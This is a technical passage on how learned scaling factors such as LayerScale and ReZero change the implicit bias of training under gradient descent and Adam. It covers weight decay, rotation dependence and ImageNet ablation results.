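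Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version for classification with yes-or-no labels in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*. When only $s$ of $d$ inputs matter and there are $n$ examples, every rotation-invariant method has an expected loss at least of order $(d-1)/n$ above the best achievable, even with early stopping. Gradient flow on the split weights $u_i v_i$, stopped at the right time, gets within order $s \log d / n$ of the best achievable loss. Their experiment used $d = 50$, $s = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, which makes these expressions 0.049 and 0.020, leaving out unknown constants. The split model reached the lower validation error.

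The advantage disappears when the training data contain the exact probability of each label, because the data then determine a single solution, and training with unsplit weights finds it too. More generally, the path of training affects the final solution only when the data allow more than one. A transformer always has more than one, because all copies of the network with a rotated residual stream have the same loss. A small asymmetry in the updates could therefore determine the stream's orientation.

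In a real layer, each LayerScale factor multiplies a whole row instead of a single weight. The closest model with proven results is the diagonally grouped network in *Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which multiplies each group of weights by one shared magnitude. If each group is the row that writes to one channel, using few groups means writing to few channels. The match isn't exact, because the network's effective weight is $u^2 v$ instead of $\lambda w$ and its conserved quantity is therefore $\tfrac12 u^2 - \|v\|^2$.

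The first analysis covers an idealized case in which all inputs are uncorrelated. Every group starts with a small magnitude $\theta$ and a direction computed from the data. During some window of training, the groups that matter are close to their true values, while the error in every other group is at most of order $\theta^{3/2}$. The analysis of correlated inputs needs a modified algorithm that rescales each group's direction vector to length 1 after every step. This algorithm tolerates only weak correlations between groups, and they must be weaker as the number of relevant groups $s$ grows. With $p$ weights, $n$ observations and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its squared error is of order $s\sigma^2 \log p / n$, which is the best possible rate. Plain gradient descent can fail on this model if the initial directions are inaccurate, even when the initial magnitudes are tiny.

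In one simulation, Li and colleagues used 100 examples to estimate 500 weights, of which 16 were nonzero and arranged in groups of four. The grouped model recovered them, but a diagonal network with no groups didn't converge because it had too few examples. Early stopping was crucial because the grouped model reached the sparse solution partway through training and then moved away from it.

The bias acts between groups of weights, not within them. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) calculate where gradient flow ends for a linear model whose weights are a vector times a scalar, when the two start with equal length. It ends at the shortest solution plus a multiple of the part of the starting vector that doesn't affect predictions on the training data. Training the weights directly, without the split, gives the same formula with a multiple of 1. Neither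 method favors any coordinate of the vector, so this gives no reason to expect a LayerScale factor to make a channel read from only a few hidden neurons. The split does make the final weights depend more on the random start. If the starting vector has length 0.01 and lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect those predictions, and the shortest solution has length 1, the part added to the shortest solution is about 0.1 long instead of 0.01.

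### Why LayerScale starts outside the sparse regime

The sparsity results need both parts to start small, or at least a difference $\delta$ close to zero. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) describes the known transition for diagonal networks. Gradient flow minimizes the sum of absolute values as $\delta$ approaches zero, and the sum of squares, which favours no axis, as $\delta$ becomes large.

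A row's length changes at speed $\kappa = \lambda^2 + \|w\|^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$, a row of effective length 0.1 has a speed of 0.2 and a row of length near zero has a speed of 0.001, so the longer row is 200 times as fast. With $\delta = -1$, the speeds are 1.02 and 1, so the longer row is only 2% faster.

LayerScale starts with a tiny factor and a stored row of ordinary size, so $\delta$ is near −1 if the row has length 1. The rows also start with almost equal lengths. With 1,000 Gaussian weights each, their squared lengths vary by only about 4.5%. At first, then, a channel gains little from already being large, and the factors diverge mostly because some random rows align better with their gradients than others. Being long gives a row a substantial advantage only when its effective length approaches or exceeds $|\delta|$. The proofs for small starts therefore show what kind of bias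 a per-channel factor can produce, but they don't imply that LayerScale will produce a strong one.

Each layer also has its own factors, and the equations above connect a channel's factors in different layers only through the loss. They don't explain why an outlier channel stands out in layer after layer.

### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Real training takes steps of finite size on random batches, and then $\delta$ is no longer exactly constant. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by

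$$\eta^2\left[(w^\top g)^2 - \lambda^2\|g\|^2\right].$$

In the first example, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes $\delta$ from −0.99 to −0.9899. That change is negligible, but gradients from random batches never settle to zero, so the changes accumulate over a long run.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that this accumulation moves the two parts of a given effective weight towards a particular division, wherever training began. This is generally the only division at which the gradient noise in the two parts balances. The drift is slow when the learning rate is small and the batches are large. In their experiments on products of two matrices, noisy training and plain gradient descent started from the same weights but reached solutions that differed by an order of magnitude. Predictions based on the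 starting value of $\delta$ are therefore most reliable early in training.

The equations for $\lambda$, $w$ and $v$ don't assume a linear model, but the results on final solutions mostly do. In a deep network, the gradient $g$ depends on all the other weights, which also change during training, and there is no comparable theorem about which channels end up large.

### Weight decay on both parts

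Weight decay adds a second bias, which doesn't need a small start. Under plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. For a split row the penalty is proportional to $(\lambda^2 + \|w\|^2)/2$. Many pairs $(\lambda, w)$ give the same effective row $v$, and decay pushes training towards the cheapest pair. Since the average of two squares is never less than the product of the two numbers,

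$$\frac{\lambda^2 + \|w\|^2}{2} \;\ge\; |\lambda|\,\|w\| = \|v\|,$$

with equality when $|\lambda| = \|w\|$. For $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, a factor of 1 gives a penalty of (1 + 25)/2 = 13. A factor of $\sqrt5$ gives the minimum, (5 + 5)/2 = 5.

A row stored whole has the penalty $\|v\|^2/2$, which pulls less strongly towards zero as the row gets shorter, so the row rarely reaches zero. The penalty $\|v\|$ pulls equally strongly however short the row is. If the loss pulls a very short row outwards less strongly than this penalty pulls it inwards, the row shrinks to zero and the channel receives nothing from the layer. Summing this penalty over groups gives the group lasso, a standard statistical method for removing whole groups of variables.

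The penalty also differs between rotated copies of a network. Suppose a layer with one input writes to two channels with effective weights (1, 1). Rotating the channels by 45 degrees can change these to (1.41, 0). With whole weights, the penalty is 1 for both copies. With one factor per channel, it is at least 2 for the first copy and at least 1.41 for the second, so decay favours putting everything into one channel. A single factor for the whole layer leads to a penalty on the length of the entire matrix, which rotation doesn't change. This factor can switch off the whole layer but not individual channels. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) gives the single factor as an example of a reparameterization that adds a symmetry without changing what the model can express. In the special state, the factor and the matrix are both zero.

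Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, prove that the split problem with ordinary decay has the same local minima as the group-lasso problem, so any solution of the first also solves the second. They also show that decay removes the influence of the starting values, because the difference $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is the decay strength. At $\mu = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.001, $\delta$ halves about every 3,500 steps. Until it is close to zero, the penalty on the split network is larger than the group-lasso penalty. In a regression with 40 groups of features, the split model matched the true group-lasso solution only when decay was strong enough to balance the two parts by the end of training.

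The effect also occurs in nonlinear models. Kolb and colleagues put such factors on the attention heads of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found that stronger decay removed more heads. Minimizing the group-lasso penalty without the split didn't produce this sparsity. These experiments used decay deliberately to remove parts of a network, so they show that the mechanism works in a transformer but don't show whether it operates at ordinary settings.

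Many training recipes exempt one-dimensional parameters, such as biases, norm gains and other scaling factors, from weight decay. Exempting the scaling factor removes the bias that comes from decaying both parts. If the decay strengths are $\mu_\lambda$ for the factor and $\mu_w$ for the stored row, the smallest possible penalty is $\sqrt{\mu_\lambda \mu_w}\,\|v\|$, which is zero when $\mu_\lambda$ is zero. Enlarging the factor and shrinking the row can then bring the penalty close to zero without changing the effective weight. Decay on the row alone also pushes $\delta$ upwards, towards the range where a split row behaves like a whole one. Whether a recipe applies decay to its scaling factors can therefore matter as much as whether it has them. The formula for the smallest penalty assumes that decay is a penalty in the loss, which is not how AdamW applies it. Jacobs and colleagues also derive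 different balance equations for sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam.

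## How Adam treats a weight stored in two parts

Under gradient descent, each part of a split weight moves in proportion to its gradient, which has the other part as a factor. The gradients are the same under Adam, but Adam divides each one by its own typical size, so a tiny factor no longer makes the steps tiny for the weights it multiplies. This changes how far both parts move and how the result depends on the channel axes.

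### A fixed multiplier acts as a learning rate

Suppose the network computes with $v = cw$, where $c$ is a fixed positive number and the optimizer updates only $w$. If the gradient with respect to $v$ is $g$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $cg$. Gradient descent changes $w$ by $-\eta c g$ and therefore $v$ by $-\eta c^2 g$, the same step it would take if it updated $v$ directly with a learning rate of $c^2\eta$.

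Under Adam, the extra $c$ multiplies both the average gradient and the root of the average squared gradient, so it cancels in the division. The stored weight moves as far as an unsplit weight would, and the effective weight moves $c$ times as far, as if the learning rate were $c\eta$. Both equivalences hold for the whole run if the two networks start with the same effective weight $v$, so the split network must initially store $v/c$.

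For example, suppose the multiplier $c$ is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.001 and the gradient $g$ is 2. Gradient descent moves an unsplit weight by 0.002. With the multiplier, the stored weight has gradient 0.2 and moves by 0.0002, so the effective weight moves by 0.00002, a hundredth as far. Adam's first step moves both the unsplit weight and the stored weight by 0.001, so the effective weight moves by 0.0001, a tenth as far as the unsplit weight.

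The constant $\epsilon$ makes the cancellation slightly inexact. Adam's first step on the effective weight has size $c\eta\,|g|/(|g| + \epsilon/c)$, so the multiplier also replaces $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/c$. AdamW's weight decay shrinks the stored and the effective weight by the same percentage whatever $c$ is. With $c = 0.1$, the gradient steps on the effective weight are ten times smaller, so decay is ten times stronger relative to them.

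Fixed per-channel factors act as per-channel learning rates. If one channel has a factor of 1 and another has a factor of 0.1, Adam trains the second at a tenth of the speed of the first, and gradient descent trains it at a hundredth. A single fixed factor for the whole layer slows all its channels equally. Few people rescale the starting weights to compensate, so a small factor also shrinks the layer's initial output.

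A multiplier sets both the scale of a weight and how fast that weight trains. Some training recipes tune fixed multipliers on a small model and transfer them to a large one. When Velikanov and colleagues made the multipliers learnable, they no longer needed the tuned starting values, but separately tuned learning rates still improved the model.

### The first step of a LayerScale factor

Now let training change the factor as well. For an effective row $v = \lambda w$, one small step of gradient descent gives

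$$\Delta v = -\eta\left[(w^\top g)\,w + \lambda^2 g\right],$$

as derived earlier. Adam's first step replaces each gradient by its sign:

$$\Delta v = -\eta\left[\mathrm{sign}(w^\top g)\,w + |\lambda|\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\right].$$

Both formulas omit the product of the two changes, and the Adam formula also omits $\epsilon$. Adam would move an unsplit row by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, so premise 2, that the split changes the path, holds under Adam too.

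LayerScale's factors start at $10^{-5}$ in a network of 24 blocks, and Adam's default learning rate is $10^{-3}$. The first step takes each channel's factor from 0.00001 to 0.00101 if $w^\top g$ is negative and to −0.00099 if it is positive, so its size grows about a hundredfold either way. The sign of $w^\top g$ depends on whether the channel's random starting row points with or against its gradient. Where the factor turns negative, the layer applies the starting row with its sign reversed.

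Adam also moves each stored weight by a full step, about 0.001. The stored weights' gradients are 100,000 times smaller than those of the effective weights, but Adam divides out this difference. In a row of 1,000 weights with norm 1, a typical weight is about 0.03, so the step changes it by about 3%. The corresponding effective weight grows from about 0.0000003 to 0.00003, almost entirely because the scaling factor grows.

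The table compares the two optimizers at the same learning rate of 0.001.

| What moves | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Factor with gradient 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Factor with gradient 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| Stored weight whose effective weight has gradient 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | about 0.001 |

Gradient descent usually needs a larger learning rate than Adam, so only the ratios within each column matter. Under gradient descent, the two factors differ 100-fold, and the stored weight hardly moves. Under Adam, all three move by about the same amount.

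After Adam's first step, the channels' factors differ in sign but are almost equal in size. Their sizes later diverge according to how consistent each factor's gradient is. A factor whose gradient keeps the same sign for 100 steps grows to about 0.1. If the sign is random at each step, the steps mostly cancel and the factor reaches only about 0.01. Under gradient descent, a factor with a larger gradient would also grow faster, but Adam removes this effect.

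Velikanov and colleagues point out that a row multiplier's gradient sums contributions from the whole row, which averages out some of the noise. The multiplier's gradient can therefore be more consistent from step to step than the gradients of the individual weights in the row, so Adam's steps for the multiplier can be closer to full size.

The hundredfold jump depends on the starting value. In networks of up to 18 blocks, LayerScale starts the factor at 0.1, and the same step changes it by only 1%. In the deepest networks, the factor starts at $10^{-6}$, and the step increases it about a thousandfold.

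### Corrections for epsilon and warm-up

With a factor $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the ratio $\epsilon/\lambda$ is 0.001. A stored weight whose effective gradient is 0.01 then takes 91% of the full first step. At an effective gradient of 0.001 it takes half the step, and at 0.00001 it takes only 1%. The factor's own gradient doesn't contain $\lambda$, so $\epsilon$ affects it much less. In a layer with small gradients, the factor can therefore change sharply while its stored weights barely change. Once the factor has grown to 0.001, the ratio drops to 0.00001 and many more weights start to move.

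Warm-up spreads the jump over more steps. Suppose the learning rate rises linearly to 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the shortest warm-up that Kaul and colleagues used in their language models. The first step has a learning rate of 0.000001 and changes the factor by 10%. If the gradient keeps its sign, the total change after $t$ steps is $10^{-6}\,t(t+1)/2$. A growing factor reaches 0.001 after 44 steps, and a falling one reaches zero after 4 steps and then turns negative. With a 10,000-step warm-up, this takes about 141 and 14 steps, respectively.

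Warm-up therefore delays the hundredfold growth by tens of steps but does not prevent it. It also makes the sign less arbitrary, because many batches contribute to it instead of one. The factor stays small for longer, so $\epsilon$ affects the stored weights for longer.

### ReZero's first two steps

ReZero's factor $\alpha$ starts at 0. The gradient of every stored weight in the layer is multiplied by $\alpha$, so it is also 0, and Adam's first step on each weight is $0/(0+\epsilon) = 0$. Only weight decay can change the stored weights at this point. The gradient of $\alpha$ is nonzero because the stored weights are random, so $\alpha$ moves to 0.001 or −0.001.

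On the second step, the stored weights have a gradient for the first time. Call it $h$ for one of them. With the usual constants $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's corrected averages are

$$\hat m_2 = \frac{0.1\,h}{1-0.9^2} = 0.526\,h, \qquad \hat v_2 = \frac{0.001\,h^2}{1-0.999^2} = 0.500\,h^2,$$

and the step is $0.526/\sqrt{0.500} = 0.74$ times the learning rate. The size of $h$ cancels as long as it is well above $\epsilon$. If the effective gradient stays the same and $\alpha$ keeps growing, the third step is 0.83 times the learning rate. The weights thus go from standing still to nearly full speed in two steps. Gradient descent would move them in proportion to $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ their second step would be a thousandth of an ordinary one.

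With a warm-up of 1,000 steps, $\alpha$ is only 0.000001 after the first step, so $\epsilon/\alpha$ is 0.01, and weights with smaller effective gradients take much less than 0.74 of a step.

If ReZero's single factor $\alpha$ becomes negative, it reverses the sign of the layer's whole output, whereas LayerScale can reverse channels individually because each has its own factor.

### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

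Adam squares each entry of the gradient. Reordering the entries reorders the squares in the same way, and flipping an entry's sign leaves its square unchanged. But when a rotation mixes entries, the result depends on whether we rotate or square first. Rotating the gradient (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), and squaring that gives (0, 2). Squaring first gives (1, 1), and rotating that gives (0, 1.41). Adam's denominators therefore don't rotate along with the network.

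*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that a variant of Adam that uses one average of squared gradients for all weights is rotation-equivariant, like gradient descent. With Adam itself, only reordering the weights or flipping their signs preserves the training run.

The two-channel example used for gradient descent shows how this combines with scaling factors. The factors are again 0.1, the stored weights are (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), and the rotation is by 45 degrees. The table gives Adam's first step on the effective weights per unit of learning rate, ignoring $\epsilon$ and the product of the two changes.

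| How the network stores the weights | Step before rotation | That step, rotated | Step the rotated network takes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | −(1, 1) | −(0, 1.414) | −(0, 1) | 29% |
| One factor per channel | −(1.1, 0.1) | −(0.707, 0.849) | −(0, 0.807) | 64% |
| One shared factor | −(1.1, 0.1) | −(0.707, 0.849) | −(0.707, 0.807) | 4% |

Under Adam every row has a mismatch, including the rows for whole weights and for a shared factor, which had none under gradient descent. The 4% mismatch for the shared factor comes entirely from Adam's steps on the stored weights, since the factor's gradient is the same before and after the rotation. Premise 3, that the effect of the split depends on the channel axes, therefore holds for LayerScale and still fails for ReZero's factor. The percentages would change if the example used other numbers.

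Under gradient descent, any dependence on the axes had to come from the per-channel factors. Under Adam, its source is harder to identify because a network without any factors depends on the axes too. Several experiments measure how much this dependence changes a trained network, but they rotate the weights, the data or the optimizer's coordinates, and none varies LayerScale. They therefore test Adam's contribution and not that of the factors.

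### Nine optimizers and a hidden matrix

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), the most detailed of these studies, examines a matrix stored as a product of two others, $W = UV^\top$. If $Q$ is a rotation, replacing $U$ with $UQ$ and $V$ with $VQ$ leaves $W$ unchanged, because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The residual stream has a similar symmetry.

Singh shows that an update rule using only the current gradient $G$ of one of the two matrices is equivariant if and only if its update has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$, where $H$ is any matrix computed from $GG^\top$. The entries of $GG^\top$ are the inner products between the rows of $G$, which a rotation doesn't change. Gradient descent has this form, with a constant $H$. A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to each entry of $G$, such as taking its sign, is never equivariant. Optimizers with memory need a separate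 argument, which Singh gives for momentum and several common methods.

Singh tested whether the distinction matters by using nine optimizers to reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit these measurements, so the optimizer determines which one training finds. The four equivariant optimizers include scalar-Adam, which is Adam with one shared average of squared gradients, and Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole matrices instead of individual entries. The table shows the average relative error over three runs and the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the solution uses.

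| Optimizer | Equivariant | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The groups don't overlap, but they separate less cleanly outside this setting. The table uses the learning rate that gave each optimizer its lowest error. At the rate that fits the measurements fastest, Muon's error rises to 0.91. On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, while signum, which steps by the sign of an averaged gradient, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. Singh also built an equivariant optimizer with an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's.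 Equivariance therefore doesn't guarantee a good solution, and a coordinatewise optimizer can find one.

Adam gives weights different step sizes, and it assigns them along particular axes. To separate these two effects, Singh replaced Adam's separate denominator for each weight with one for each row of $U$ and $V$. Rows can then still have different step sizes, but the update is equivariant. The error fell from 0.570 to 0.461, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam. Restoring the symmetry closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and the rest came from the different step sizes of the rows. For effective rank, the same change closed about 60% of the gap.

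In another test, the choice of axes changed the solution but did not make it systematically better or worse. Singh ran Adam on 12 problems, each from four randomly rotated starting points. The rotation changed the fitted matrix by 33% on average, but the error by only −0.008, a difference consistent with chance. Reordering the coordinates and flipping signs moved the starting weights just as far, but changed nothing beyond rounding error. Since the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, no set of axes can be best on average.

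The difference also persists with small steps. On four sets of satellite and aerial images, Singh filled in missing values and compared the resulting matrices at the same training loss. At a learning rate of one millionth, Adam's matrices differed from gradient descent's by 5% to 18%, while Scalar-Adam's differed by less than 0.1%.

### Why the sparsity argument weakens under Adam

Singh's work is also relevant to the argument that per-channel factors favour solutions with few large channels. That argument holds only if the most useful products grow first, as they do under gradient descent from small initial values. When updates use only the sign of each gradient, these products no longer grow first.

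Singh proves this for a model with two independent products. Suppose both start at 0.000001, and the first has a target of 1 and the second a target of 0.25. When gradient descent has brought the first to 0.9, the second is still only about 0.00005. Under the sign rule, the square roots of both products grow at the same constant speed, so the second reaches 0.25 before the first reaches 0.9.

Adam behaves like the sign rule while gradients are consistent, so the sparsity results for gradient descent don't apply to LayerScale under Adam, even when the initial values are small enough to meet their conditions. If Adam and LayerScale together produce outlier channels, the explanation probably involves something else, such as how consistent the gradients are or the effect of weight decay.

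### Rotated twins of a transformer

Singh then looked for the same effect inside attention heads. A head compares tokens using the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both in the same way leaves its behaviour unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers on the same data in the same order and measured how far their outputs drifted apart. There were four kinds of pair, or "twins":

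- Gauge twins start with the same function, but one has its query and key matrices rotated.
- Identity twins start with identical weights, which checks the code.
- Noise twins differ by random changes of about one ten-millionth, which shows how far rounding errors alone could separate them.
- Different-init twins start from unrelated random weights, for comparison.

The first model had two layers and 64 channels, and learned to add numbers modulo 47. Under Adam, the gauge twins' outputs already differed by 0.36% at step 1, about 10,000 times the difference between the noise twins. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. The initial rotation leaves these products unchanged, so the heads had learned different comparisons. Accuracy was still almost the same, differing by at most 0.23 percentage points in repeated runs.

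Under both scalar-Adam and gradient descent with momentum, the gauge twins stayed as close as the noise twins. Under Muon, the gauge twins drifted apart, but the noise twins drifted just as far, which suggests numerical instability rather than a dependence on the axes. The split under Adam at the first step also appeared in a six-layer model trained on text.

This affects merging, which means averaging the weights of two trained networks. Singh first rotated the heads of one twin to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging Adam's gauge twins on text then raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms). With the equivariant optimizers, averaging left the loss unchanged or lowered it very slightly. Merging networks from unrelated starts raised the loss by 1.72 nats, so the rotation accounts for an increase about 3% as large.

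The penalty also depends on when the twins separate. It fell to between 0.002 and 0.003 nats when they shared their first 100 training steps. After 300 shared steps it was gone, even though their query-key products still differed by 28%. Two networks can therefore merge without a penalty even when training with Adam has led them to different solutions.

Singh found the same early split in LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. One of the two starts at zero, like ReZero's factor, so rotated copies begin with the same product. After one Adam step on text, their products were 79% apart, and after fine-tuning they were still 28% apart. The copies' losses differed by less than 0.001 nats. Starting one part at zero therefore doesn't protect a weight stored in two parts from Adam's dependence on the axes.

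### Rotating the data or the optimizer's coordinates

In Singh's transformers, the rotation changed the solution much more than its quality. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, describe a case where rotation also changes the quality. They trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane, for which the best possible boundary is curved. Adam found a curved boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent found a straight line. They then rotated all the data by $\pi/32$, or 5.6 degrees. Gradient descent's line rotated with the data, but Adam's boundary became a straight line that was worse than gradient descent's.

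Their proof replaces Adam with the sign rule. Each hidden neuron has two weights. Under certain conditions on the data, rotation gives the two gradients of every neuron the same sign at every step, so both weights always change by the same amount. All neurons end up pointing along the same diagonal, and the boundary is the line $x_1 = -x_2$ whatever the rotation angle. The experiment at 5.6 degrees falls outside the theorem's conditions but gave the same line.

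DePavia and colleagues restored the curved boundary by rotating the parameters to axes calculated from the gradients and raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 3. Adam then found a curved boundary that followed the data at every angle. With the larger $\epsilon$ but the original parameters, the boundary was nearly straight even for unrotated data. Rotating the parameters therefore changed what Adam learned, even though the rotated parameters can express exactly the same functions as the original ones. LayerScale is a different kind of reparameterization because it multiplies the weights by learned factors instead of rotating them.

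Other experiments have tested whether the usual axes help Adam train faster. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) left the network unchanged but rotated each gradient before passing it to Adam, then rotated the resulting step back. A random rotation across all parameters slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but had little effect on ResNet-50, an image network without attention.

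Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with a rotated Adam and found it slower than the variant with one shared average, so Adam's advantage over that variant depended on the axes. On ResNet18, a smaller image network, rotation raised Adam's training loss from 0.036 to 0.049, still below the shared-average variant's 0.079. Xie and colleagues explain Adam's speed by the sum of the absolute values of the loss's second derivatives, which also depends on the axes. Their estimate of this sum for GPT-2 rose from 2.4 to 14.4 under rotation. But Maes and colleagues found a type of rotation that increased the sum and slightly improved training, so the sum cannot be the full explanation.

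That rotation mixed only weights leading to the same output of a matrix. It did no harm in any of the three networks, whereas mixing weights that come from the same input slowed the transformers. Differences in step size among the weights of one output therefore seem to matter little, while differences between outputs seem to matter more. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, each output is a channel, and its weights form the row that a LayerScale factor multiplies. But in a matrix that reads from the stream, the harmless rotation mixes weights from different channels, so the slowdown doesn't show that Adam needs the stream's own axes to train quickly.

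## What training runs with learned scaling factors show

A weight stored in two parts takes different steps in training from a weight stored whole, but both could still end up at the same value. Training runs can test this because networks with and without foldable factors can compute the same functions. If everything else is equal, a lasting difference must come from how the network stores its weights or from their initial values, and most published runs change both at once.

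### ReZero and the small start

Bachlechner and colleagues explain ReZero's benefit with a toy network of $L$ single-neuron layers that share one weight $w$ and one factor $\alpha$. Its output is $(1+\alpha w)^L x_0$. With $w = 1$ and $\alpha$ fixed at 1, a 32-layer network multiplies its input by $2^{32}$, about four billion. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth. If $\alpha$ starts at 0, the network at first copies its input, and the learning rate only has to shrink polynomially.

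An unsplit network could start the same way with $w = 0$, so the toy network illustrates the value of small initial layer outputs, not the value of the split.

The larger experiments used several optimizers, but not plain Adam. With Adagrad, an older coordinatewise optimizer, a 32-layer ReZero network without attention fitted a set of small images 7 to 15 times faster than three alternatives. Networks of up to 10,000 layers also trained successfully.

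Bachlechner and colleagues trained transformers with LAMB, which computes Adam's step and then rescales it layer by layer. They counted the steps that 12-layer models needed to reach an error of 1.2 bits per byte on enwiki8, a dataset of Wikipedia text. ReZero needed 8,800 steps and an ordinary transformer with warm-up needed 13,690, so ReZero was 56% faster. When $\alpha$ started at 1 instead of 0, ReZero needed 14,506 steps, more than the ordinary transformer.

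After full training, however, all three 12-layer models had the same error, 1.17 bits per byte. Premise 4 requires an effect that lasts until the end of training, and this one did not. In deeper networks, the scaling factor's starting value did have a lasting effect. With 64 layers, the ordinary transformer and the ReZero version that started at 1 both diverged, while the version that started at 0 reached 1.11. With 128 layers, ReZero reached 1.08.

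In the 12-layer model, factors that started at 1 fell to small values within about 50 steps. After that, they behaved much like factors that started at 0, rising to a peak and then slowly declining. Factors that started at 0 ended with an average size of 0.09 in the 12-layer model and 0.019 in the 64-layer model, close to one divided by the number of layers.

Bachlechner and colleagues also trained convolutional image networks using gradient descent with momentum. These networks contain BatchNorm, which normalizes each channel over a batch of images and then multiplies it by a gain. Each layer's output starts at zero if either a single ReZero factor or the gains of the layer's last BatchNorm start at zero. A 56-layer network had an error of 6.58% with the single factor and 7.84% with the zero-initialized gains. It reached 80% accuracy after 15 passes through the data with the single factor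 and after 39 with the gains. This may be because, under gradient descent, a shared factor receives the summed gradients of all its channels, so it can move away from zero sooner.

### One factor per layer or per channel under AdamW

Under AdamW, per-channel factors did better. Touvron and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and measured the percentage of images classified correctly. All variants in the table keep LayerNorm, so even the network without added factors has LayerNorm's gains. The small starting value is 0.1 for networks with 12 or 18 blocks, $10^{-5}$ for 24 blocks and $10^{-6}$ for 36.

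| Added factors | 12 blocks | 18 blocks | 24 blocks | 36 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| One per layer, start at zero | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| One per layer, small start | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| One per channel, start at zero | 79.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| One per channel, random small start | 80.2 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| One per channel, equal small start (LayerScale) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
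| One per channel, frozen at LayerScale's final values | 80.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

When per-channel and per-layer factors started at the same small value, per-channel factors won by only 0.1 points at 12 and 18 blocks, where that value was 0.1. They won by 1.3 points at 24 and 36 blocks, where it was very near zero. When the factors started at zero, per-channel factors won by 1.1 to 1.4 points at every depth. The advantage was therefore large only when the factors started at or very near zero.

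Adam's update rule may explain this. A factor that starts at 0.1 barely changes at first, so the channels stay nearly equal and LayerScale behaves much like a single factor shared by all channels. A factor that starts near zero gets its size and sign from the first few steps, and separate factors allow that sign to differ between channels, which a shared factor does not. Touvron and colleagues did not test this explanation.

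The advantage may also depend on the rest of the initialization. Fixup, an earlier method, uses one learned factor per layer, starting at 1, and rescales the other initial weights. With LayerNorm and warm-up added back, it scored 80.7, 82.0, 82.3 and 82.4 at the four depths. This was slightly better than LayerScale in the two shallower networks and 0.1 and 0.5 points worse in the two deeper ones.

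Making the channels unequal from the start did not help. At 24 and 36 blocks, the random factors start between zero and at most 0.00002, and Adam should overwrite such small differences within a few dozen steps. The results with equal and random starts still differ by 0.3 points at both depths. Touvron and colleagues give no error bars, so gaps of this size may be chance. The gaps of more than a point between per-layer and per-channel factors are less likely to be chance, especially because they recur across depths.

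### Training again with the factors frozen

The last row of the table comes from a control experiment in which Touvron and colleagues trained the network again with the factors fixed at the values LayerScale had learned by the end of training. They wanted to know whether having the right values was enough or whether the factors had to be learned during training.

Freezing the factors made almost no difference at 12 and 18 blocks (+0.1 and −0.2 points), but it lowered the score by 1.2 points at 24 blocks and 1.3 at 36. This removed most of LayerScale's benefit at 24 blocks and all of it at 36, where the frozen network did slightly worse than the network without added factors.

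Both versions can compute the same functions and finish with the same factors, so the final factors alone can't explain the accuracy of the deeper networks. Fixed factors act as per-channel learning rates under Adam, so the control also rules out the possibility that the final factors help only by setting good learning rates. Something about how the factors change during training matters, as Touvron and colleagues also conclude for their deepest models. This supports premise 2, that the split changes the course of training, for Adam-type optimizers, which are the most relevant here.

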